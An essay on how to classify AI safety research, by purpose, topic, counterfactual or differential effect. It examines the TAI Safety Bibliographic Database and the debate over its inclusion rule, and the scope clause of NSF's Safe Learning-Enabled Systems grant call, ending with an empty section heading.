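# Classifying research as safety work by its purpose or by its side effects

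## What it means to classify research by purpose or by effect

AI safety research studies the harms that AI systems cause or may come to cause, and ways to prevent them. It includes theoretical work on whether very capable systems would pursue goals that conflict with human interests, experiments on existing models, and proposals for regulation. The field's borders are unsettled because much of what makes an AI system less dangerous also makes it more accurate or useful, and a fair amount of ordinary engineering makes systems slightly less dangerous. Anyone measuring how much safety research exists therefore has to decide whether to classify work by its purpose or its effect.

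Foundations face this choice when deciding which applications their safety money can fund, and people who count papers face it too. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research output across many areas of AI, found no authoritative definition of safety research, no journal of record and no single category in the main paper repositories, so it wrote its own definition. Companies that report their own safety spending also have to pick a rule, and an auditor can't check the resulting figure without knowing the rule. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that the borders of a discipline also affect which researchers are regarded as experts and listened to in political debate.

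### The kinds of research

Safety research, in the plainest sense, aims to reduce harm from AI systems. Capabilities research aims to make them able to do more, or to do it better. Within safety research, alignment means trying to make a system pursue the goals its makers or users want. Interpretability research examines a model's internal computations to explain how it gets from input to output. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs altered to make the model misbehave. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. Richard Ngo writes in *Defining alignment research* that doing this for any non-trivial safety property would take significant research breakthroughs.

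Ngo, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, adds a class that people tend to forget, applications research, which he counts as neither alignment nor capabilities. He puts most machine learning research in this class because it improves performance in some narrow domain and is unlikely to generalize very far. If he is right, counting all non-safety research is a poor way to measure capabilities research. He thinks some published ratios of alignment researchers to capabilities researchers are very misleading for this reason.

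### The tests

Under a purpose test, research counts as safety work if people did it to reduce harm, while under an effect test it counts if it makes systems safer, whatever the reason for doing it. Suppose a company retrains a medical chatbot on better data to win customers, and the chatbot then recommends fewer dangerous doses. This counts as safety work only under the effect test. The drop in dangerous doses is a by-product, also called a "co-benefit" or "incidental benefit". Projects often have more than one aim, so a purpose test usually has to distinguish the main purpose, without which the project would not exist, from a secondary purpose, which shaped the project but did not cause it.

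A topic test counts research as safety work if its subject appears on a list of safety subjects, such as interpretability or robustness, regardless of the research's motives or results. The test is easy to apply because a reader or a keyword search needs little more than the title and abstract, but the classification depends on who wrote the list.

The counterfactual test for a claim about purpose is whether the work would have gone ahead if nobody had cared about safety. If it would have, safety was not the main purpose, even if the researchers claimed it was in their grant application. Because nobody can observe what would have happened, the evidence has to be circumstantial, such as a competitor with no safety team doing the same work.

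The differential test is a stricter effect test that counts only safety gains beyond those that come with general improvement in capability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) explains the reasoning with three imaginary models. Models B and C both beat model A on some measure of safety, but only C has also gained in general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems. B is more clearly an improvement in safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. The paper calls C's extra capability a "capabilities externality". It recommends that researchers measure how much their method changes both the safety metric and something that correlates with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. *Safetywashing* (2024) applies much the same standard. Its title refers to what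 can happen without one, when a developer trains a larger model and advertises the result as progress on safety.

Research often fails, and effect tests of either kind, read literally, exclude failed research from a safety budget. If a two-year study of deception in language models finds nothing usable, it has made no system safer, so a funder would leave it out of the total but still count the chatbot company's better data. The funder could count expected effects instead, but those are forecasts, often made by the applicant.

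Ngo doubts that anyone can make such forecasts well. Important research tends to connect subfields in ways that become apparent only as the work goes on. He cites Darwin, whose study of barnacles and finches led to principles governing all life. He also lists work done in the name of alignment that has raised capability or plausibly will. Scalable oversight, research on supervising models that outperform their supervisors, can catch misbehaviour but will probably also help companies produce good training data. Researchers who agreed about the effects would still disagree about which ones are good. The harder someone thinks the alignment problem is, the more of the existing research they will consider useless or harmful.

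### Intended and foreseen effects

Philosophers of action have an older version of the distinction between purpose and by-product: the distinction between what an agent intends and what the agent merely foresees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the bombs will kill just as many civilians. Both foresee the deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them, as a means to his end. An agent can therefore be certain of an effect without aiming at it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal treatment of intention, tests whether an agent intended an outcome by asking whether guaranteeing that outcome under an alternative action would make the alternative just as good for the agent. Suppose a robot surgeon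 operates and the patient dies. Guaranteeing that the patient would also have died without surgery does not make withholding surgery just as good for the robot, so the robot did not intend the death.

The check also works fairly well for research. If a laboratory would do its planned work on accuracy even when assured that dangerous errors would fall by the same amount without it, the fall in errors is a by-product of the work. This holds even if the managers foresaw the fall, welcomed it and publicized it.

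The distinction between purpose and side effect is hard to apply where the safety result and the useful result are nearly the same thing. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no clear resolution of it. *Alignment and capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example from AI. If alignment means getting a system to do what its user intends, and the user of a chess program intends it to win, then a program that wins more is both better aligned and more capable. It seems meaningless to ask which of the two the programmer intended.

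Ordinary usage favours the purpose test, at least for benefits. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, told 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely for profit, having heard that it will also affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, 77% said that he had not helped it intentionally. Across this and a second experiment, people assigned a lot of blame for the bad side effects (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and very little praise for the good ones (1.4). A company that counts profitable by-products as safety spending wants credit that most of these people refused the chairman. The parallel is imperfect, since the chairman says that he doesn't care about the environment, and few AI companies would say that about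 safety. If people's approval of an effect sways whether they call it intentional, two auditors with different opinions of a company may also classify the same project differently.

### Whose purpose counts

A purpose test must also specify whose purpose counts. A researcher might study how neural networks store facts because she finds the puzzle fascinating, while her team's job is to detect deception in models. The company funds the team because customers want reliable products, and her paper opens with a paragraph on catastrophic risk because she is sending it to a safety workshop. These are all real purposes of the same project. Someone counting papers sees only the one stated in the text, while an auditor with access to the company's records might see the team's brief and the budget line. The researcher's own motive may not be recorded anywhere.

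In the comments under *Defining alignment research*, one commenter proposes that research is alignment research when the researcher's main goal is to make AI systems aligned. Ngo replies that this definition would exclude the work of many interpretability researchers, who mainly want to understand how neural networks work. It would include a training run for a frontier model if the people running it wanted to study the result for alignment's sake, and he would bet that a number of people on the scaling team at the AI company Anthropic think this way. He also worries that classifying research by motive would direct grants to people who express the right beliefs, and that readers couldn't classify a paper by an unknown author without investigating the author.

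The commenter answers that people usually just state their motives, and that researchers can judge their own motives much more easily than the long-term impact of their work. That seems right for someone choosing what to work on, which is what the definition was for. It is less reassuring when funding depends on the stated motive. The commenter concedes that grantmakers should go by whether the proposed research looks useful for alignment, not by the researcher's intentions.

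Ngo himself proposes classifying research by its content. Research is closer to alignment the more it deals with worst-case behaviour rather than average performance, and the more it tries to understand a model's cognition rather than just its outward behaviour. This is a refined topic test that a reader can apply without knowing the author, though Ngo admits that the placing of each subfield is subjective.

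The purpose of research can also change over time. *RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the old division of science into basic and applied research because it depends on the individual researcher's motivation at the time of the work, which is too short a window for judging what research achieves. Classifying safety research by purpose has the same problem. A method can start as a safety project and continue as a product feature, with the same people doing much the same work.

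### The Safety Conception

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the most developed defence of a purpose test. On what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if its aim is to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Expected results matter only for setting priorities, since people in the research community they recommend would rank projects by their expected contribution to reducing harm. A hopeless project with the right aim therefore still counts as safety research, though nobody should fund it. Work aimed at improving accuracy does not count, even if it happens to prevent accidents. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a looser definition that would admit work with other aims, but they reject it because they cannot see what would unify the resulting projects.

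They discuss two rival conceptions at length, both narrower than their own. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals exclusively or primarily with catastrophic harm from future systems. They object that this arbitrarily excludes a lot of standard technical work, such as research on adversarial robustness, which concerns present systems just as much as future ones. They also object that it marginalizes bias, misinformation and privacy. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, the discipline of identifying hazards in engineered systems and managing the risks. That would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents have reasons to seek power, and proposals for licensing large models.

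Part of their case against the Catastrophic Conception also counts against their own view. They write that two papers could report similar experiments when only one can frame its contribution in terms of future systems, and they call it gatekeeping to let that framing decide which paper counts as safety research. But the Safety Conception would also separate two papers with similar experiments if only one were presented as harm reduction. The definition also doesn't specify whose aim matters. And because they allow a project to fall within several disciplines at once, the definition doesn't show how to divide the project's cost between them so that the shares add up to the total.

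### A budget of 100

Suppose a laboratory spends 100 on research. Of this, 5 goes to studying deceptive models and 15 to a training method that began as a safety project and now also improves the product. Another 30 goes to accuracy, which happens to reduce dangerous errors, and 50 to making the models faster. Safety's share depends on the rule:

| Work | Cost | Only work with no other use | Main purpose | By-products at 40% | Any benefit |
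|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Training method | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 30 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Speed | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Safety total** | **100** | **5** | **20** | **32** | **50** |

The 40% is a weighting coefficient, a fixed share of the cost, modelled on those used to account for climate spending. Strictly, such a coefficient is for secondary purposes, and the accuracy work had no safety purpose. But the laboratory could easily claim one, and it would have a reason to, because the claim would let it count 12 units as safety spending.

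The total could also exceed 50, because faster models make it cheaper to run a safety check on every answer, so the speed work could be counted as having some safety benefit too. A topic test could produce 5, 20 or 50, depending on whether its list of topics includes the training method and "reliability". Under the differential test, the 30 for accuracy would probably not count unless dangerous errors fell by more than the general gain in accuracy would explain, and the training method might not count either.

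The result of the counterfactual test for the training method changes over time. When the project began, the laboratory would not have paid for it without a concern for safety, so all 15 counted as safety spending. Now the product team would pay for it anyway, so none of it counts. An auditor who reapplies the test each year would report that safety spending fell from 20 to 5, even though the laboratory had not cancelled anything.

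## A bibliography that admitted only papers motivated by safety

In December 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, after assessing the purpose of more than 1,500 papers and posts. TAI, or transformative artificial intelligence, usually means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors judge safety organizations by their research. They also hoped that others would build on the list, for instance by writing a continually updated review of the field.

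The core of the database is about 360 items that 17 organizations with an explicit safety focus produced between 2016 and 2020. The organizations include small nonprofits such as Ought, university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, and the companies DeepMind and OpenAI. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage of their journal articles, conference papers, books, white papers and manuscripts from those years. They collected about 570 further items less systematically: older work, blog posts, and research from organizations without a safety focus.

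For donors, they charted each organization's papers and citations, dividing the credit for joint work equally. They called the drawbacks of measuring research this way "massive". One of the 17 organizations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had by then stopped publishing its research by default, so a donor who judged it by its 2020 papers would have learned almost nothing about its current work.

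### The admission rule

For a paper to be included, its contents had to be "directly motivated by, and substantively inform" the challenge of getting good outcomes from transformative AI. The requirement to inform that challenge makes this test stricter than Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception, which requires only the right aim.

The motive also has to be the safety of transformative AI in particular. Riedel and Deibel mention research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, as work they don't want to include wholesale, because capabilities and near-term safety motivate it. The rule generally excludes articles on autonomous vehicles, even though an engineer trying to stop driverless cars from hitting pedestrians clearly has a safety purpose. It generally admits articles on the foundations of decision theory for artificial general intelligence.

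A paper doesn't have to mention TAI to be included. Some researchers leave the subject out for appearance's sake, and Riedel and Deibel didn't want to penalize them. Riedel later said that they hoped to find and support people at institutions where talk of TAI would seem too weird.

Finally, the rule applies the counterfactual test, excluding a paper if someone would probably have written it even without any concern about TAI safety. This is mostly because there are "far too many papers that are merely relevant to safety". If relevance were enough, two people working in their spare time would have had to catalogue a large part of machine learning.

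These provisions are awkward to apply together because the rule doesn't require a mention of TAI, which would be the easiest evidence of motive to check. The counterfactual test therefore often requires guesswork. Riedel and Deibel concede that judging motivation is inherently subjective, but they accept this because the alternatives they considered would have either excluded the discreet researchers or admitted every paper on adversarial examples.

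The remaining criteria are looser. The work must be intended for researchers, which admits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* but excludes popular articles. It doesn't have to be peer reviewed, and its quality only has to be good enough for a preprint server, although blog posts need some standing in the community. It must have substantive content on safety, not just capabilities, but speculative papers get the benefit of the doubt. This rule excludes philosophy narrowly about the moral worth of animals, even though Riedel and Deibel think it is relevant to safety because an AI with bad goals regarding animals would be dangerous.

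A public sample of the labels suggests that the rule was hard to apply consistently. As one would expect, the sample excludes a New York Times article on AI safety research and a paper on learning more efficiently from images. But it includes a 2005 manuscript by Max Tegmark and Bostrom on how often planets are destroyed by events such as vacuum decay. The abstract doesn't mention AI, and the paper seems unlikely to have depended on anyone's worry about it. The sample also includes a 2018 manuscript by Hélène Plisnier and colleagues on letting a human teacher override a learning agent. Its abstract is about agents already in use and lists both faster learning and safer behaviour as benefits. Riedel and Deibel expected mistakes. They kept a tag for ambiguous papers and asked safety researchers to help classify them.

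### Whether outsiders could reproduce the labels

The sample exists because a benchmark reused the labels. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), which Riedel co-authored, collected 11 text-classification tasks of the kind that people give to research assistants. One was to predict whether the database counted a paper as TAI safety research. Models and human workers got instructions and 50 labelled examples, and the test set contained 1,639 more papers.

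Five crowd workers voted on each of 100 papers from the test set to produce the human score, an F1 of 0.609. F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses, and is averaged here over the two labels. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.5 because the two labels are about equally common. The language model GPT-3 scored 0.656. GPT-2, a much smaller model that was already old, scored 0.612, about the same as the workers.

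Alex and colleagues attribute the result to the AI safety expertise the task requires. That is plausible, but inconsistent labels could also produce low scores. With only 100 papers in the human sample, the gap between the workers and GPT-3 doesn't mean much. A better check would be to have two safety researchers label the same papers independently, but the benchmark had no expert baseline. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports the first model to beat the crowd workers' average over all 11 tasks, by 75.8% to 73.5%. That average also covers bank queries and complaints on Twitter, so it doesn't show how well the model recognized safety papers.

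The crowd result is still discouraging for an auditor, because people with written instructions and 50 worked examples could barely reproduce the judgments from the papers' bibliographic details and abstracts.

### Near-identical papers from different institutions

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made the most useful criticism of the rule within hours, in the comments under the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. He thanked Riedel and Deibel for the list but complained that it favored large organizations like DeepMind and CHAI.

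Steinhardt compared two papers that Dan Hendrycks published as first author in the same year. AugMix is a method for training image classifiers to cope with distorted pictures, and Common Corruptions is a benchmark that measures how well they cope. The database included AugMix but not Common Corruptions, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. The main difference Steinhardt could see was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought this bias probably hurt junior PhD students most, and he acknowledged that he was biased in favour of some of the people he was defending.

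He raised the same problem about verification, where researchers try to prove that small changes to an input can't change a model's answer. The database included Aditi Raghunathan's work on this, which Steinhardt had co-authored. It left out similar papers from Zico Kolter's group, one by Eric Wong and one by Jeremy Cohen.

Riedel answered that the bias was towards safety organizations rather than large ones, and if anything towards small ones, because they tended to reply to his emails. He and Deibel had found papers by asking the organizations and going through the references of review articles. They had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers, which he admitted wasn't fair. On reflection, he thought he wouldn't include Hendrycks's papers, because they would have appeared even if nobody did research for the sake of TAI safety. He still added the papers by Hendrycks, Wong and Cohen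 for the time being, but guessed that next year's review would drop them because their motivation was too near-term.

Steinhardt then argued that if Wong and Cohen were removed, about half of DeepMind's robustness papers, which the database covered fairly comprehensively, should be removed too. Those DeepMind papers had almost identical topics, and some were follow-ups to Wong's. Riedel agreed that he would drop most of them.

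This answer is consistent, but it confirms the complaint about how the list was compiled. The DeepMind papers were included because DeepMind was counted as a safety organization, and similar work from elsewhere was mostly never considered. Nobody had assessed the motive behind each DeepMind paper and found it different from Wong's. Steinhardt suspected that judging by motivation instead of results makes this worse, because people rely on an organization's branding to assess motivation. Riedel agreed that it can contribute. When a paper doesn't state its purpose, it is easy to infer one from the organization that published it, but this is unreliable for a company like DeepMind, where only part of the research concerns safety.

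Steinhardt also disputed the counterfactual test. He accepted that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require a paper to be that irreplaceable, and said that most of the included CHAI and DeepMind papers would fail too. He conflated two counterfactuals. Riedel asked whether the paper would exist in a world without concern for TAI safety, while Steinhardt asked how soon someone else would write the paper if it didn't exist. If two safety teams are working toward the same result, each team's paper is replaceable, although neither would exist without concern for safety. Steinhardt was right that replaceability has little to do with motivation, but replaceability isn't part of the published rule.

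### What Riedel meant by "motivation"

When pressed, Riedel explained that he meant a paper's motivation in a technical sense, as what distinguishes its topic from all the other topics someone could examine. The question is whether that topic is "unusually likely to lead to TAI safety results down the line". He added that this had nothing to do with the author's altruism.

This is a forecast of a topic's effects, no longer a test of purpose. Two people working on the same problem get the same verdict, even if one is worried about human extinction and the other wants to sell a better camera. Purpose might still count if we asked why a topic attracts attention and included it when the reason is safety, though the purpose would then be the field's and not the author's. But people may take up a topic for safety and get nowhere, or take it up for money and find something that matters a great deal,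 so this still differs from asking whether the topic is likely to produce safety results.

The disputed cases depend on this difference. Steinhardt noted in a later comment that MIRI had discussed verification in the past and that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, was excited about it. If their hopes are justified, verification is unusually likely to lead to safety results, and the papers by Wong and Cohen would qualify under Riedel's explanation. The published rule excludes them if people would have written them anyway. Riedel leaned towards excluding them for that reason, so he was still applying the counterfactual test even though his explanation had changed.

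He also listed requirements for any replacement. It couldn't depend on a paper's importance or quality, which he and Deibel couldn't assess. It had to admit papers explicitly about TAI safety and couldn't exclude others merely for not mentioning it, but it also couldn't admit every relevant paper. Beyond the explicit papers, he wanted those that safety researchers were unusually likely to want to read and that safety donors would want to fund. This is close to defining safety research by its readers, which suits a bibliography but is circular as a measure of the field, because someone first has to decide who the safety researchers are.

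Others still used "motivated" in its ordinary sense. A summary drafted for the Alignment Newsletter and posted under Riedel and Deibel's announcement described the bibliography's contents as papers "motivated by safety".

### A rule that penalizes success

In his best argument, Steinhardt imagined that a small group at MIRI had worked on verification and the academic community had taken little notice. He expected that the group's papers would have met the bibliography's criteria. In reality, academics took up verification eagerly, which he credited to two early papers, by Wong and Kolter and by Raghunathan and colleagues, that showed promising ways forward. This outcome seemed to him strictly better than the imagined one, so he found it odd that a safety bibliography would include the MIRI papers over the real ones.

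Riedel replied that MIRI would probably have explained the connection to TAI in the paper, making it easier for him to see, but that the explanation might also mislead a non-expert like him into seeing more of a connection than there was. He would rather leave out the imagined MIRI papers too. When inconsistencies like this came up, he leaned heavily towards including none of the papers concerned, because he didn't have the resources to do anything else.

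That treats everyone equally, but the problem Steinhardt identified remains. A research programme that persuades other machine learning researchers to work on its problem gradually disappears from the count, like the training method in the imaginary budget of 100.

Steinhardt suggested admitting at least the early work that led to an important line of research, such as the first papers on adversarial examples. Riedel was open to this and thought an ideal database would use some such criterion. But he described himself as a layman who couldn't tell, even from the abstracts, that the verification papers were notable. A raw citation count wouldn't help, because he would need to know how often TAI safety papers cited the work. He and Deibel had tried following citation trails, but they found too few new papers per hour.

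The strict rule has some value for a donor who wants to know what safety money buys, because that donor should discount research that would have appeared without the money. A list without Wong and Cohen would, however, badly mislead someone who wants to know how much useful work exists on making AI systems robust. The database was better suited to the donor's question, but only if the judgments about motive were right.

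### The fall in papers from 2019 to 2020

The choice of organizations affected the results as much as the rule did. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 technical papers from safety organizations in 2019 and 50 in 2020, where "technical" means work on the design and understanding of AI systems, as opposed to forecasting, governance and strategy. When they included papers from all organizations, the count fell only from 92 to 82. When they added blog posts and other web content, it rose from 125 to 161.

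| Technical safety items counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from safety organizations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers from all organizations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Papers from other organizations (by subtraction) | 19 | 32 | +68% |
| All organizations, with web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The same motive rule produces a decrease of nearly a third or an increase of more than a quarter, depending on whose work it is applied to and in what format. The papers from other organizations increased by two thirds, although the numbers are small and the coverage is patchy. The web figures are even less reliable, because a typical blog post contains less research than a paper and Riedel and Deibel had collected the posts haphazardly.

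The bibliography's compilers said they didn't understand why the count of technical work fell in 2020, and they found no strong evidence for any explanation. The count fell at all the largest contributors, including CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so one organization's change of policy can't be the whole explanation. The pandemic may have contributed, since most of the missing items were conference papers, but conference papers on governance and strategy increased. Organizations are also slow to learn of their own staff's latest work, and review articles can't cite papers that appear after them. These delays would lower the 2020 count, but they don't explain why only technical work fell.

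They had a sensible reason for leaving the other organizations out of their main analysis. A safety organization can send a list of its papers, but someone has to find the rest in review articles, and the results depend heavily on which reviews exist. Still, counting only papers from safety organizations adds another purpose test, applied to the employer. If safety research moves from specialist organizations into university departments, the count will fall even when the total is growing.

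### What later surveys did with the rule

Riedel and Deibel released the database under an open licence in May 2021, and that August the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute launched a search site for it. The newest data on the site dated from December 2020. The institute expected updates every several months or so, but users later asked for papers from the previous couple of years. The review at which Riedel expected to drop the robustness papers doesn't seem to have produced a new edition. The rule depended on two people's judgment, so it was hard to keep applying it without their time.

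Riedel is now one of two managing editors of a journal whose scope doesn't depend on motive. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) requires work to advance the understanding of AI and says that "mere relevance or token connection is insufficient". A paper should also be the most valuable thing to read now for at least some alignment researchers. This scope keeps two ideas from Riedel's exchange with Steinhardt, that relevance is too low a bar and that the readership matters. A board of expert editors judges quality, which he and Deibel couldn't do. A commenter on an earlier announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, questioned the name because people do a lot of foundational work that is intended to help alignment eventually but definitely isn't about alignment. A topic test might miss that work, though a purpose test would count it.

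The 2025 shallow review of technical AI safety, the third in an annual series, kept motive in its definition, covering technical work "intended to prevent future cognitive systems from having large unintended negative effects". The reviewers did not adopt the counterfactual exclusion, however, and they sorted the field by research agenda, spending about two hours on each. One of their categories is improving models by optimizing their output, which they say the post-training teams at most AI companies work on. They estimate that it has more than 500 full-time equivalent staff "in some sense" and list most of the industry as its funder. Much of that work would presumably go ahead without any concern about future systems, because customers want models that follow instructions, so Riedel and Deibel's rule would have excluded it. A test of intention is much easier to meet when it applies to a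 whole agenda than when each paper must pass it.

Other trackers have dropped motive as a criterion. *The Guardrail*, a website that collects new preprints daily, uses a language model to rate each paper's relevance to AI safety and sort it into one of ten areas, including robustness. Another project, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, uses Anthropic's model to condense the literature into a database that other AI systems can search. Riedel and Deibel rejected relevance as a criterion largely because it would have admitted more papers than they could handle. That volume is much less of a problem when a model does the reading, but a donor who wants to know which papers safety funding made possible still needs some evidence about motive.

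## A grant programme that excluded safety as a downstream effect

Riedel and Deibel had to guess why existing papers were written, whereas a funder can make applicants explain their work before paying for it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) did this in its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (NSF 23-562). A learning-enabled system is any system that includes machine learning, such as a driverless car or a hospital's diagnostic software. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years on about nine awards a year, each worth up to $1.5 million.

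NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. The call followed a year of negotiation, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, an announcement on the Alignment Forum. The partners could watch the review process and read anonymised reviews, but NSF chose the winners.

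### The scope clause

NSF refused proposals that applied existing machine learning methods without considering safety characteristics such as robustness, and proposals that studied learning-enabled systems without also focusing on their safety. It also refused proposals that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect" of raising standard performance metrics "unrelated to safety", such as accuracy on standard tasks.

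Read literally, this exclusion concerns how the work makes a system safer, not why the researcher does it, although it looks like a purpose test. If an engineer wants to raise the accuracy of a car's vision software only because a friend died in a crash, her purpose is safety, but her proposal is still out of scope. A mathematician who studies rare failures because they are interesting, and has no particular concern about accidents, could be in scope. The two tests will usually agree, because people who mainly want fewer accidents tend to propose work on accidents.

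The word "primarily" lets a project get some of its safety benefit from higher accuracy, as long as most of the benefit comes from something else, though NSF didn't set a percentage. Without that word, the clause would exclude any proposal with any safety benefit from better performance, which could be most proposals that improve a model.

The exclusion applies only to metrics "unrelated to safety", so it does not cover metrics that measure both performance and safety, such as the collision rate of driving software. If the clause had covered all standard metrics, NSF might have had to reject a project aimed directly at reducing collisions.

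Those words also leave the clause's largest gap, because accuracy does affect safety in some systems. For software that detects pedestrians, accuracy on a standard set of street photographs has an obvious bearing on whether pedestrians are hit. NSF's example suggests that it would still reject a proposal to raise that score. Elsewhere in the call, it gives the reason that a fixed test set provides "only limited assurance" about conditions the system has never encountered. But NSF also lists prediction errors among the behaviours that developers must prevent. By its own account, a more accurate system is therefore safer in at least one respect, but NSF declined to fund safety gains obtained that way.

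The clause doesn't bar projects from increasing capability. An interpretability project might do more to help companies build stronger models than to help anyone find faults in them, and still be in scope because its safety benefit wouldn't depend on a performance score. NSF even invited methods for improving performance by directly adapting a model's internal logic. The differential test is stricter because it would count the extra capability against the project.

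### Two proposals on road signs

Suppose a car's software misreads 6% of the signs in a standard set of photographs. On real roads, it dangerously misreads 200 of every million signs, for example by mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Two teams apply for money to improve it.

One team proposes a better training method for general image recognition. It expects to halve the errors on the standard photographs, and dangerous misreadings should also halve. The other team proposes to generate images of road signs in snow, glare and fog, find the combinations of these conditions that cause the software to misread them, and make the car slow down when the software's confidence is low, but it expects no change in errors on the standard photographs.

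| | Now | Accuracy project | Rare-failure project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on standard photographs | 6% | 3% | 6% |
| Dangerous misreadings per million signs | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| In scope for NSF | | No | Yes |

An effect test would favour the accuracy project, which prevents 100 dangerous misreadings per million signs, compared with 60 for the other project. NSF's clause excludes it because all of that benefit comes from the better score. I think the exclusion is defensible if carmakers would pay for better image recognition anyway, since NSF's money would then add little. If nobody else would pay, the clause results in 40 more dangerous misreadings per million signs.

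The rare-failure project would remain in scope even if its extra images also cut the standard errors to 5%, because most of its safety benefit would still come from the work on snow, glare and fog. The decision would be harder if the accuracy team rewrote its proposal to promise better accuracy in snow. That metric is related to safety, but a generally better model will probably read snowy signs better too, so reviewers would have to judge how much of the gain went beyond the general improvement. *Safetywashing* tries to separate the two statistically for benchmarks.

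### The sections an applicant had to write

NSF required four labelled sections in every project description, on top of its usual requirements:

- **Components:** the parts of the system that learn, and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** a plain-language account of what safety means for the whole system, and why it is critical there.
- **Safety Plan:** the conditions under which the system is supposed to be safe, and a technique for establishing how far it is.
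- **Validation:** a plan to demonstrate the promised safety by simulation, prototyping and integration with actual systems.

NSF would return a proposal without review if any of these was missing. For grants above $800,000, the validation had to include an experiment on an actual learning-enabled system.

These sections let reviewers check more than the applicant's sincerity. The rare-failure team can write the Safety Plan easily, because its project is to specify dangerous conditions and test for them. The accuracy team would have to invent one. If it wrote that the car was safe whenever the software read signs correctly, a competent reviewer would notice that the plan didn't cover snow or what the car does after a mistake.

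NSF can't establish an applicant's motive from the sections, and a skilled applicant could add a respectable safety plan to work that was going ahead anyway. Even then, NSF still benefits, because the applicant has promised to measure safety and to say how.

### Why attackers were out of scope

NSF also excluded research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries. This exclusion was based on topic, so a team could work on adversarial robustness solely to stop vandals from causing crashes with stickers on road signs and its proposal would still be out of scope. Riedel and Deibel also left most work of this kind out of their bibliography, but they did so because they doubted its motive.

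The boundary is awkward to apply because the same method can deal with both stickers and mud. An applicant could be refused for describing the method as a defence against vandals, but considered if they described it as protection against dirt. The scope clause includes no reason for the exclusion.

### The first awards

In the first round, NSF announced 11 projects totalling $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million it had planned for the year. Judging by its short summaries, most seem to fit the clause comfortably, but the winners had all read the clause before writing their proposals and may have worded them to fit.

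The clearest fit is *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University. According to its abstract, the project will develop methods for assessing and verifying the safety of autonomous systems, with tests on small self-driving vehicles. The researchers also want to make the verification tools more scalable and efficient. Nothing in the abstract depends on the vehicles driving faster or recognizing more objects.

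A University of Virginia project called CRASH looks for rare but realistic scenarios in which driving software fails, then improves the software so that the failure doesn't recur. This makes the product better, but the project still passes because the researchers start from the failures and any general improvement comes afterwards. The word "adversarial" in its full title refers to a testing technique that generates difficult traffic, not to someone attacking the car.

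SpecsRL, at the University of Pennsylvania, is harder to classify. The team is training a robot to cook pasta and set a table, according to *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, published by ASSET, the university's centre for trustworthy AI. The researchers write logical specifications of what the robot must do and must avoid, and illustrate them with visual examples. Dinesh Jayaraman, one of the investigators, mentions examples of what it means to boil water and what it means not to spill it. The first teaches a skill and the second prevents an accident, but the researchers use the same specification language for both. He hopes the work will help his mother have a robot in her home within ten years and not have to worry about the kitchen chores.

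SpecsRL probably passes, since the team also plans to monitor the robot as it works and to construct situations that make it fail. Its safety would come from those parts and from the prohibitions, rather than from better cooking scores. But an auditor who counted the whole grant as safety spending would also be counting the money spent on teaching the robot to boil water. NSF never had to split the cost, because it only had to decide whether to fund the project.

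### Enforcement

Outsiders can see mostly the procedural side of enforcement. NSF staff can return a proposal that lacks a required section without judging its content. Deciding whether the safety in a complete proposal is "primarily" downstream takes expertise, so NSF relies on a programme officer and usually three to ten outside reviewers. The review criteria it added for this call repeat the four required sections but not the scope clause.

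NSF treats reviews as confidential. It sends them only to the applicants and, without the reviewers' names, to its two partners. The public list of winners can't show how many accuracy projects the reviewers turned away, or how many researchers read the clause and didn't apply. If the clause worked well, most of its effect would be to deter researchers from applying.

Researchers who receive an award must send NSF annual reports on what they have accomplished and published. A programme officer looking for a project's drift from safety towards performance might find it in these reports.

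### What the 2025 workshop concluded

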